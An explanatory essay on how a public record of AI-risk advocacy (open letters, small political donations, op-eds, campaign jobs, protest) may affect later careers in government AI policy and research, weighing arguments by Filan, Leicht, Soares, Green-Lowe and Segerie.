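# How Public Advocacy on AI Risk Affects Later Careers in Policy and Research

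## What counts as an advocacy record and who looks at it

Public advocacy on AI risk means trying to persuade governments, companies or voters to act against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Those dangers include AI helping people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons and, in the most extreme case, systems that people can no longer control. Advocates sign open letters, write articles, testify before legislators, lobby and march. Some do this for a living, while others are students or engineers who do it only once.

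Suppose a graduate student in machine learning is worried about AI risk. A friend asks her to sign an open letter calling for limits on AI development, and a campaign group offers her a job for a year. In five years she may want to test AI models for the government, advise a senator or run a research project, and the signature or the job could help her, hurt her or make no difference. Advisers have variously told people in her position to keep a low profile, speak openly, or tailor their record to the job they want. No study appears to have measured how an advocacy record affects careers in AI policy or research, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence: experiments on the credibility of scientists who advocate, hiring and vetting rules, a few reported personnel cases, and the career histories of known advocates.

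An *advocacy record* is everything a later employer can find that shows a person publicly pressing for action on AI risk, including signatures, posts, articles, testimony, jobs at campaign groups, protests, and arrests. A private conversation is part of the record only if somebody writes about it. *Reputational spillover* is the effect of the record on how people judge that person in a later job outside advocacy. It can help or hurt; a well-argued article, for example, may lead a think tank to contact its writer. When one campaign group hires a campaigner from another, the record counts as ordinary work experience rather than spillover.

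One possible employer directly concerned with AI risk is a small, political unit of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its own web page still uses the abbreviation CAISI. NIST, the standards institute that houses the unit, says in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* that the unit's staff make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as skill at hacking or making chemical weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are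 reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the unit was allocated $10 million a year and had no permanent leader. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the unit invited AI experts to express interest in federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with non-profits. The graduate student might well respond.

### Forms of advocacy, from the least exposed to the most

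The items below are ordered roughly by how easily a stranger can find them and how hard they are to undo, which are the two properties that matter to her.

A technical paper with a policy conclusion is one of the least visible forms of advocacy. For example, a paper might measure how much a model helps with hacking and end by recommending mandatory tests. The paper is permanent, but most of its readers are specialists, who see the recommendation alongside the evidence for it. An author who changes her mind can publish again, which researchers regard as normal.

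Signing an open letter takes a minute but is hard to reverse. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. On launch day a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), posted a plain-text copy of the whole list in *Pacing the Frontier*, with 867 named and 267 anonymous signers (1,134 in total), their employers and 70 public comments. A signer whose name the organisers later removed would still appear in that copy. The anonymous signers were better protected, but not every letter offers anonymity. A signer also can't easily claim that someone else entered her name. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind several of the best-known letters,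 says in *All Open Letters* that it verifies email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review signatures before it publishes them. A later employer may also hold a signer to every word of a letter that someone else wrote.

A single post under one's own name is trivial, but posts accumulate, and they are harder to undo than they look. Covington's *A Primer for Navigating the Presidential Appointee Vetting and Confirmation Process* (2024), a law firm's advice to people in line for US government appointments, treats deletion as a delicate decision because a nominee who removes a post critical of the president without telling the vetters could lose the nomination or the job if they find it later.

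Op-eds and testimony are more deliberate than posts, and they stay in newspaper archives and official records that the author doesn't control. Covington warns that vetting questionnaires may require a list of all published writings and significant speeches, sometimes with no cut-off date, so the list can include a student newspaper article from decades ago.

Paid work at a campaign group goes on the CV, where every employer will see it, and leaving it off means leaving a gap or lying. *AI safety advocacy*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on high-impact jobs, describes posts as different as an in-house lawyer who drafts bill text and an organising director who plans protests. A hiring manager in a hurry may see only the name of the group, not what the person did there.

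Lawful protest has the most debatable place in this order. A marcher in a crowd may leave no record, but a speaker photographed outside a laboratory leaves a picture that circulates without her arguments.

Civil disobedience, or deliberately breaking the law in protest, is at the far end of the range of advocacy. It is the only form that adds a police or court file, which the protester can't edit and background investigators routinely search. According to Covington, a past conviction, sometimes even for a misdemeanour, could end a nomination. 80,000 Hours, which otherwise encourages advocacy careers, rejects lawbreaking as immoral and ineffective.

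### Who looks

A *gatekeeper* is anyone who can admit or block a candidate. Several gatekeepers can review the same record, and they look for different things.

- A political personnel office wants people who will advance the government's agenda and won't embarrass it. It fills the posts of political appointees, officials whom the government of the day chooses and can remove for political reasons. In the United States there are about 4,000 of these, and roughly a quarter need a Senate vote as well.
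- A manager in the career civil service looks for qualifications and, by law, must hire on merit and not on party. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to the institutions where AI policy gets made, adds a caution: some analysts think that recent Trump administration policies bring political vetting into this hiring too.
- A congressional office wants someone its member can trust, who fits the member's party and gets on with other offices.
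- A think tank looks at what the candidate has written, and often at whether it suits the institution's political position. No formal credential settles the matter in AI policy, according to Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, so written output "counts for a lot". He had worked at OpenAI, in universities and at the US Department of Energy.
- A university or an AI laboratory looks first at the quality of the research, which brings in peer reviewers and funders as gatekeepers of their own. A laboratory will also want to know whether a critic of the industry can work inside it.
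- A vetting officer checks honesty, reliability and exposure to pressure. Partnership for Public Service's *Ready to Serve*, a guide for prospective appointees, notes that everyone whom the federal government hires must go through a background check; some jobs also need a security clearance, an official decision that a person may see classified information.

Many jobs involve more than one of these people. According to the Partnership for Public Service, almost every political appointee goes through an ethics review of personal finances and a search of public records with interviews, alongside the clearance process. A researcher at CAISI would in principle deal only with the civil service manager and the vetting officer, while its director also needs the approval of political superiors. The distinction between the two jobs may be changing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to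 White House* relayed a report in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

Scrutiny continues after hiring. The American Cornerstone Institute's *Social Media Pitfalls*, a training lesson from a conservative policy group, warns that political posts made while in office can keep an official from getting a promotion or a transfer to another agency.

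### Four charges that people run together

When somebody says that a public record "looks bad", they may mean any of four things.

*Partisanship* is the appearance of attachment to one political party or faction, whether or not the attachment is real. *Alarmism* is the charge that someone overstates a danger, and even an accurate warning can attract it. *Unreliability* is doubt about whether someone will keep confidences and carry out a policy she argued against. *Guilt by association* attributes the views or behaviour of a group, a funder or a former employer to a candidate, regardless of what she has said or done herself.

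An advocacy record can easily draw one criticism, such as alarmism, without drawing others, such as partisanship. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the signers. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, had also signed. With both names on the list, it would be hard to call someone partisan for signing, but easy to call them alarmist for seeking to ban something that nobody has built yet.

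Conversely, a candidate may have said nothing about AI but donated to a congressional campaign and joined a party's student club. *The US AI policy landscape* treats both as partisan signals that can help a candidate with one party and hurt them with the other. Strictly, neither is part of an advocacy record, but both come up in the same search. Many employers would also hesitate to hire an engineer who had given a reporter an internal memo about a modest safety flaw, because she might seem unreliable even if nobody thought her partisan or hysterical.

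Association can also count against a candidate, as in a well-documented case from outside AI. In 2014 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against Debo Adegbile, Obama's choice to head the Justice Department's civil rights division. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Presidential Appointments Vetting Guide* (2020), he had earlier been litigation director of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, and had been involved in a brief for Mumia Abu-Jamal, who had been convicted of murdering a police officer. This wasn't purely a matter of association, because Adegbile did work on the brief, but representing a client doesn't make a lawyer responsible for what the client did. Collin Burns is a clearer example from AI policy. He lost the directorship of CAISI after the White House realised that he had worked for the AI company Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director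 Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post.

Official forms don't always treat a person's associations, party and causes separately. According to the Partnership for Public Service guide, the Obama White House used a single question to ask appointees whether they had been publicly identified "with a particular organization, candidate or issue". Someone who had signed an AI letter would arguably have to answer yes, as would someone who had spent a season canvassing for a senator.

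The distinction matters because a remedy for one charge may not help with another. Having co-signers from both parties protects an advocate from seeming partisan but not from seeming alarmist. Years of measured publications may answer the charge of alarmism, but they don't resolve objections to a former employer.

Whether advocacy looks alarming also depends on who else supports it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that co-founders and chief scientists of the leading laboratories had taken up a demand that once came mainly from outside critics. It quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that his company had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", so an OpenAI employee who signed it was hardly defying her employer. A congressional office might not view the same signature as calmly.

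### The careers nobody sees

Looking only at what became of famous advocates can't settle how advocacy affects careers, because it leaves out people who failed or never applied. This error is called the *selection effect*.

Suppose 100 people campaign publicly on AI risk. Twenty of them later apply for jobs in government or research, and employers hire five, who become well known. Someone who looks up prominent former advocates will find five good careers and no failures, and may conclude that speaking out is harmless or even helpful. But the success rate among applicants is 25 per cent. The 15 rejections leave no public trace, and the rejected applicants probably never learn the reason. Of the 80 who don't apply, some want other work. Others may assume that their record has ruined their chances, and if they are right, the damage is larger than the 25 per cent suggests.

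Even the 25 per cent means little without a comparison with people of equal ability who kept quiet. If employers hired ten out of twenty such applicants, the advocates did half as well, but if they hired only two, the advocates did more than twice as well. The five famous careers would look the same in either case. Equal ability is also hard to match, since many prominent advocates were eminent before they spoke. Geoffrey Hinton was a celebrated computer scientist long before he signed the superintelligence statement, so his standing afterwards reveals little about how signing would affect a graduate student.

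News reports of personnel cases tend to overstate the harm advocacy does to careers, because reporters cover a director who loses his post within days but not a hiring manager who notices an old signature and makes the offer anyway. Biographies of successful advocates understate the harm through the same kind of selection.

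## The case for keeping a low public profile

Nobody knows how often an advocacy record damages a career. The argument for keeping a low profile works even if the damage is rare, provided that it is serious, that the candidate can't foresee it, and that speaking publicly would have achieved little anyway.

A graduate student who signs a public letter at 24 may apply for a government job at 34, and the letter will still be online. She can explain it but not withdraw it, and if its warning turns out to be wrong, people will still associate her with the error. She also doesn't know who will read it. CAISI has had three names under two presidents, so someone who signed a letter in 2023 could hardly have guessed whose approval she would need in 2026.

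One person's objection may be enough to reject a candidate. If five gatekeepers review her record and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is about 23 per cent. Her signature, meanwhile, would add very little to a letter like "Pacing the Frontier", which has 1,134 signers.

Speaking out can't be undone, so staying quiet for now also keeps both choices open. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and proponents of a low profile argue that a young person who is unsure what she will want should preserve it. This argument assumes that her warning about AI risk will be about as valuable later, which is doubtful if the decisions that matter are being made now.

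### The three-dollar donation

Small political donations are the clearest example of a small gain set against a large possible loss. In *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Daniel Filan (2025) wrote that several people in AI governance had told him job applicants were accidentally ruling themselves out of AI policy jobs by making small political donations, particularly of less than $10. Donations to US candidates are public, so officials of the other party can find them. Filan concluded that giving about $3 "can significantly damage your career" while doing little for the politician. He suggested that anyone unwilling to give more than $100 should consider whether the donation is worth the harm to their career.

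The argument is unusually easy to check for a political donation, because the donor knows exactly how much she gave and that it won't decide an election. The public record is searchable by her name and shows which party she supported. Unlike an article, a $3 donation contains no reasoning that might impress a hostile reader. Giving to both parties as a hedge probably doesn't help. When a reader of the LessWrong version of *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* suggested it, the reply was that a gift to the wrong party probably hurts more than a gift to the right one helps.

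All of this is hearsay. Filan describes it as a "thing people have told me that seems right", and he names no candidate, job or administration. The people who told him may not have known for certain, since employers rarely explain a rejection. He also wasn't recommending silence. In the same post he calls Donald Trump "extremely bad", which a Republican personnel office would presumably object to.

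*Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a longer essay, suggests that the problem is narrower. Its writer, a technical person who consulted about seven people in policy, had heard of someone who missed a fairly important political appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier, and had heard many similar stories, but none about the career civil service. The writer estimated that giving Democrats more than $10,000 makes it about 20 per cent harder to become a civil servant under the Trump administration, and thought that donations matter little for technical posts below leadership level. These are guesses too, and reviewers of the draft disagreed about whether the writer's bar was too high or too low. If the guesses are roughly right, a tiny donation might keep someone from becoming director of CAISI but probably not from becoming a researcher there.

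The essay also has a warning for people who have never donated to a politician. Its writer thinks that public affiliation with AI safety or effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good) might currently be a bigger barrier to government work than party affiliation, and that this was also true under Joe Biden. The essay includes a quiz in which readers who score 11 or more count as exceptionally good candidates for a Republican administration and should avoid donating to Democrats. Readers lose one point for public affiliation with AI safety, twice the deduction for being a registered Democrat. They lose another point for having worked at a strongly affiliated institution, and one more if people regard that institution as "doomer-coded". They gain four points for a security clearance and three for leading an organisation. The writer admits that the scheme is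 "kind of silly", but under its weights good qualifications can outweigh the points lost for a record of public campaigning.

A commenter on Filan's post, tlevin, agreed with him and would set the threshold well above $100 for people actively pursuing policy careers, but listed exceptions. In tlevin's view, a donation does little harm to the donor's career if she has already given to the same party, or if she wouldn't realistically serve under the other party anyway. That could be because she couldn't get a federal job, wouldn't be willing to work for that administration, or has already left a permanent online record of criticizing that party.

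As the exception for existing critics implies, the case for a low profile is weaker for people who have already spoken publicly. Silence protects a clean record, and someone who has signed three letters and written an op-ed has much less left to protect than a student who has done nothing. The person who posted the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the longer essay drew a similar conclusion about donations, advising people who plan to give Democrats less than $1,000 to consider giving either nothing or more than that. If giving any amount does much of the damage to a donor's career, a small gift is the worst choice because it does that damage while contributing little.

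### Damage from other people's advocacy

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that an expert can also lose standing because of what other campaigners do. He was responding to efforts to turn worry about AI into a popular movement, with marches, a media tour and an organised body of voters.

Few people outside a small expert circle know the arguments about AI risk in any detail, so Leicht argues that a visible movement would shape what most people think the field is. To attract large numbers, its organisers would have to simplify the arguments, and they would recruit people whose main complaint is about jobs, the environment or technology companies. Eventually someone would overstate a claim, and opponents would blame everyone who works on AI safety. He thinks shared funding makes this worse because it gives opponents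 a documented link between the protesters and the policy researchers.

Leicht acknowledges evidence for the opposite effect. Research on environmental protest suggests that vocal activists can benefit moderates, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. But on his reading, this happens only when people see the moderates as clearly distinct from the radicals, and he doubts people would see them that way if AI safety's own funders and organisations had built the movement.

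Leicht's other example is the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove. He attributes the vote to popular opposition that politicians believed was genuine, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If safety groups had organised this opposition beforehand, supporters of the moratorium could have called it manufactured. He adds that senior administration officials already watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can link to the major funders.

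That last claim matters most for careers, though Leicht gives no names and is writing about organisations, not job applicants. If officials discount a group's advice because of its funders, they may well discount its former staff too. Collin Burns's loss of the CAISI directorship suggests that a former employer can be enough to lose someone a post. The rest of Leicht's argument is a prediction, and "Pacing the Frontier" shows that the politics have changed since he made it.

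Leicht does praise expert advocacy, and he prefers narrow groups with a specific constituency, such as Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on legislation against child sexual abuse material. By his reasoning, the graduate student could testify on a particular bill but should be wary of speaking at a mass rally.

### Writing that employers expect

Complete silence could also hurt a candidate's chances of getting some of the jobs she is keeping quiet for. In June 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps people start careers in emerging technology policy, published a guide for Washington interns in its newsletter, *Launchpad*. According to the guide, applicants to think tanks often need a policy brief or blog post, while a strong letter to a constituent is more useful for a job in Congress than a ten-page research paper. Nearly every policy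 employer wants to see a memo that explains a complicated issue clearly and presents options. The guide recommends putting serious effort into one or two good pieces.

Someone seeking a job in Congress can stay almost entirely out of public view, since a memo or constituent letter can remain private until an employer asks for it, but a think-tank candidate who needs a published brief can't. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* reports that nearly all the people its author knew who had got good government roles had first tried to establish themselves in policy circles. It gives the example of Dean Ball, a prolific writer whose traditional conservative career did not keep open the option of working for a Democratic administration.

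In the most defensible version of the low-profile view, people can still publish analysis but should avoid activities that add little to a CV and are easy to hold against them, such as signing petitions, making small donations and insulting politicians.

### An invented calculation

The student's expected loss from speaking is the chance that she later applies for a job, times how much speaking lowers her chance of being hired, times the value of the job. On this view, she should speak only if speaking now is worth more than this loss.

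The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone deciding whether to sign an open letter on AI risk has a 30 per cent chance of later applying for a particular government job, where she would do 1,000 units of good. If she applies, she has a 20 per cent chance of getting the job if she hasn't signed and a 15 per cent chance if she has, as would be the case if one employer in four rejected all signers. The expected loss from signing is 0.30 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 15 units, so she shouldn't sign if her signature would do 2 units of good.

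| What changes | Chance of applying | Fall in chance of being hired | Expected cost | Sign for 2 units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 5 points | 15 | No |
| She will probably stay in industry | 3% | 5 points | 1.5 | Yes |
| The employer hardly minds | 30% | 0.5 points | 1.5 | Yes |
| One official always blocks signers | 30% | 20 points | 60 | No |
| The employer likes the letter | 30% | 5-point rise | −15 | Yes |

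Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the loss. She has a fair idea of whether she will apply, but the effect on hiring is much harder to guess, and it is the only input that can turn the loss into a gain. With the other numbers unchanged, a fall of 0.7 points is enough to make signing a mistake. This is why the case for a low profile is so persuasive for minor acts, though it is less persuasive for major ones. If she were one of the few specialists who could explain a dangerous flaw to a committee about to vote, her testimony might be worth 50 units, and she should give it unless she was sure it would lead to a veto.

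People easily overestimate the value of a job that an advocate might lose by speaking publicly. Its value depends on how much more good she would do there than the person who would otherwise get it. If the runner-up is equally able and shares her worries, losing the job hurts her personally but makes almost no difference to the world.

### If everyone waits

The calculation assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. If a thousand people each decide not to sign because one signature adds little, there is no letter. If they all wait until they hold senior posts, where a warning would carry more weight, they may never give it, because senior officials have more to lose by speaking and their superiors may forbid it.

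In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) claims that most policymakers and members of the public have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI, while policy organisations protect their respectability as if the problem were persuading people who already know about it. Alfour has an obvious stake in the matter, since he devised a campaign about this risk for the advocacy group ControlAI. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* makes a similar complaint about individuals, noting that little more than 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington over AI. Its writer believes that more people than that work in AI safety.

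This reply is weaker against the advice on donations, because other people can replace lost donations more easily than a warning from people who build AI systems. One LessWrong reader asked how much would be lost if huge numbers of people gave up political activity so that a couple of them could get government jobs. Another offered a rough upper limit of 200,000 effective altruists giving $50 each. That comes to $10 million, but the commenter put it at $1 million and doubted that it would change many races once spread across candidates.

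The number of jobs matters too. If a thousand people each had the student's 30 per cent chance of applying and 20 per cent chance of success, 60 of them would be hired. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* expects that influential government roles requiring seniority and a deep understanding of AI risk will need between one and five people, and calls a need for more than 40 hard to imagine. Most of the thousand would therefore be protecting their records for jobs that don't exist. For this reason, the paper argues that only the people best suited to government should refrain from donating. The same reasoning would let most others sign letters.

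Even those few may be more careful than they need to be, since governments relax their standards in an emergency. The essay's example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom the Manhattan Project employed despite his known Communist ties. But the government held those ties against him in 1954, long after the war, when it revoked his security clearance.

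## The case for speaking openly

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), by Nate Soares, urges people to say what they actually believe about AI "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. He thinks a blunt warning about AI usually makes listeners think more of the speaker, whereas the low-profile view assumes it makes some of them think less.

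Soares argues that listeners notice whether a speaker is embarrassed by what she is saying and tend to copy her attitude. They are more likely to treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if she sounds ashamed of it, and to take it seriously if she sounds as though she is describing an obvious and serious threat. He adds that she has no need to be embarrassed, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and the field's most cited researchers say there is a real problem.

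Soares also thinks that softened claims sound evasive. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he discusses people who fear superintelligence but talk about terrorists using chatbots because it seems more respectable. He argues that listeners will find the substitute slightly off, for the same reasons the speaker thinks it secondary, and will decide that she is either confused or hiding something. Either way, they won't want her as an ally or trust her information. Soares is writing about persuasion, but the point also applies to hiring. A candidate who dodges questions about a letter she signed may hurt her chances more than the letter did.

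*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, not being rude. A footnote in the LessWrong version says a speaker can tell a senator that he needn't agree, offer to discuss her reasons whenever he likes, and work with him on shared interests in the meantime. But if she thinks the danger is substantial, she shouldn't ask him to care about it on the grounds that even a tiny chance matters.

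### A dinner and a book

Soares's third claim is that officials are often more worried than the people who brief them. His main example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they were worried AI would begin improving itself and become a superintelligence that wipes out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares can't share all the details of such dinners. He says he sometimes hears the objection that politicians are probably just saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

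His other evidence is how people responded to the book, which is as blunt as its title. He thinks that he and Yudkowsky asked only seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave qualified praise. He doubted that AI is on course to cause human extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. The seventh said they had no time. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reports similar surprise at the response from scientists and academics. Its writer had believed that far more people privately found the threat credible than would publicly endorse such a book, and now suspects that the gap is smaller.

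Five out of seven is impressive for a book with that title, but it is weak evidence about hiring. Someone who praises a book commits to almost nothing, whereas an employer who hires an advocate may have to defend the choice to superiors and answer for the advocate's later statements. The book's website quotes six people from national security, but all of them had left the government or military posts that make their praise impressive, so they no longer needed a political personnel office's approval.

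People with more to lose were quieter. Most elected officials declined to comment, as did most people who work in AI. Soares reports that some members of Congress praised the book privately but that none would yet endorse it publicly. Hiring is mostly a private decision, so a member who quietly agrees with a job applicant's public views could hire her without endorsing anything. But the same member might worry that an opponent would find her past statements and ask about them.

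Some members of Congress have since become more open about AI risk. In 2026 Casar, Ramirez and colleagues signed a public letter asking the Speaker of the House to schedule hearings on the dangers of AI. Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, a transcript of a broadcast clip, quotes Representative Greg Casar saying that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. It isn't clear whether courageous advocates caused this change. One of Soares's critics on LessWrong had attributed the earlier change of mood in Washington almost entirely to AI becoming more capable, while Soares gave more credit to people who had spent two years making the case bluntly. Either way, an office whose member wants to ban superintelligence is unlikely to reject someone for having signed a letter calling for a ban.

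### Two readings of a veto

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend had helped draft the bill, and Soares had advised making it much more explicit about extinction and the need for regulations with real force. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed.

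The friend concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and a more diluted version might have become law. Soares thought the bill had been too timid. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said that it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares took these remarks to mean that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry. He thought the mistake was natural, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than an annual report.

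The veto is consistent with both the view that the bill was too bold and the view that it wasn't bold enough. It would favour one view only if it were more likely under that view than under the other, and nobody can rerun 2024 with a different bill to find out. Soares admits that the evidence didn't favour either his view or his friend's. In the comments, he recalled telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he allowed that hindsight might be distorting his memory. If he remembers correctly, he and his friend partly disagreed about the bill's purpose.

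The friend later said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what Washington would take seriously, but still wasn't sure a bolder bill would have done better in 2023. Job applicants have the same difficulty learning from experience. Someone who played down her views in an interview and didn't get the job may not know whether she was rejected for her views or for playing them down.

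### Stating a contested belief

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments on the essay that people shouldn't seem ashamed of what they are saying. But he thought it was generally a mistake to present a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, has misjudged how many people agree with her, or is an ideologue, and they will find it harder to say they disagree and ask for her reasons. Shlegeris recommends stating concerns plainly while signalling which of them are contentious. For instance, he tries to convey that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take our stuff.

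Soares replied that it is usually helpful and kind to consider what the other person believes, and that he wasn't asking anyone to pretend to be certain. He objected to people dwelling on whether the chance of catastrophe is 25 or 90 per cent when they could say that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Another commenter, who disagrees with Soares on many things, accepted his advice about how to share concerns but wasn't convinced that people should always share them.

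Shlegeris's version is probably safer for an applicant. A hiring manager who hears an applicant say that extinction is obvious may suspect alarmism and doubt that she can work with colleagues who disagree. If the applicant says what she thinks, how sure she is and where informed people differ, the manager has less reason for either worry. Experimenters have tested whether audiences think less of scientists who advocate, but neither man cites their work.

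### The argument for more advocates

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington. His seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), argues that the field should move people and money from research into advocacy. In his account, an AI company that releases a dangerous product early captures much of the profit while the public bears most of the risk. Research can describe this incentive but can't change it. Politicians can, but good policy ideas don't spread by themselves, so somebody has to explain them.

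Green-Lowe expresses the value of the field's efforts as Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, better ideas achieve almost nothing. Doubling Q helps exactly as much as doubling P, so the formula alone doesn't favour advocacy. Green-Lowe also has to claim that P is now much easier to raise, which he supports with a comparison to building houses. A surveyor is worth employing if he makes a thousand builders more efficient, but not if there are only two builders and one has to stop putting up walls to do the surveying. Green-Lowe treats making law as the core task, with lobbying one step away from it, drafting a bill two, commenting on someone else's proposal three, and most academic work on AI governance four.

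His best evidence that advocacy is neglected comes from meetings. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices that were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. A few months later a district office director asked him for material explaining what a data centre is, which takes no new research to answer.

The formula leaves out the possibility that advocacy does harm, which is what worries Leicht. Green-Lowe had already replied to an earlier argument of Leicht's that any serious bill will meet opposition, however long advocates wait. He counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. He takes the danger of looking partisan more seriously, but thinks an average of four hours' training per person can deal with it. That seems optimistic, at least for advocates who have already posted something partisan.

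Green-Lowe also criticises keeping a low profile. Some organisations that work on catastrophic risk present themselves as mainstream think tanks with broad interests. He argues that politicians who believe this have no particular reason to call such an organisation in an AI emergency, while those who see through it have no reason to trust the organisation. An individual who keeps her concern about AI off her CV could face the same dilemma, although she would still be able to reveal it later.

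### What the researcher-to-advocate count measures

Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers in AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He used the public websites of relevant organisations, and some information from LinkedIn, to sort people by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors and everyone working on technical AI safety.

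He calls the results approximate and admits to making snap judgements about who works on AI governance. He also excluded CAIP's ten staff because he expected the group to run out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Readers can't easily check the list because he didn't publish it. He explained that many people in AI policy value discretion and that some organisations want to avoid attacks from politicians such as Cruz.

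Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, reuses Green-Lowe's count in his post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). At one point he applies it to US AI safety as a whole, which is too broad because the count didn't include technical researchers.

Neither Green-Lowe nor Segerie shows that fear for their careers keeps people out of advocacy. The ratio compares filled jobs, and a job exists only if somebody pays for it. Evidence of fear would be advocacy groups with money and vacancies but few applicants, or researchers who turned down advocacy jobs because of what later employers might think. Green-Lowe mostly blames funders. He argues that the main funders' staff are dominated by academic researchers and that these funders assess grants too informally. Segerie adds that research has more status and is safer to fund, and that funders treat a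 second group with the same message as redundant, even though repetition is how people get convinced. The closest Green-Lowe comes to describing career fear is a worry about money. He says experienced lobbyists with families and mortgages avoid new organisations that can't promise to exist in a few years.

Segerie's evidence of self-censorship relates more directly to the fear that leads people to keep a low profile. He says that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction freely with him obscure the subject in public. In one case, about ten civil society organisations prepared a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, because they feared that officials who disagreed with one risk would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. It had also removed the page about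 risks from its website to look more institutional, which Segerie now considers a mistake.

Segerie also notes that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A reader who had an AI model check the submissions found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted that his keyword had been too narrow but maintained that fewer than 1 per cent discussed extinction or human disempowerment. Even the lower figure doesn't prove self-censorship, because many of the organisations may not believe in the risk. His own experience is better evidence, since he knew what the people involved thought privately. But it shows only that they expected to lose access if they spoke openly, and they may have been wrong.

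### Whether advocacy helps the advocate

Speaking openly could reduce the danger from AI while damaging the speaker's career, or do the reverse. Campaigning may help her career by giving her contacts in government, name recognition and practical knowledge of how policy gets made. If later employers value these enough, the benefits to her career will outweigh the harm.

Soares claims that people are more receptive to those who speak frankly. He doesn't argue that frankness helps their careers, and he would presumably want them to speak even if they lost a job over it.

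Green-Lowe comes closest to arguing that advocacy helps later careers. He argues that people become good at politics only by practising it, and that full-time advocates learn from officials' reactions which explanations work. He thinks research and writing are a very inefficient way to build political relationships, although academic expertise can secure a first introduction. These skills and relationships are forms of career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that open later jobs. But he recommends them because they strengthen the movement, and he doesn't claim that a federal agency or a research group would value them.

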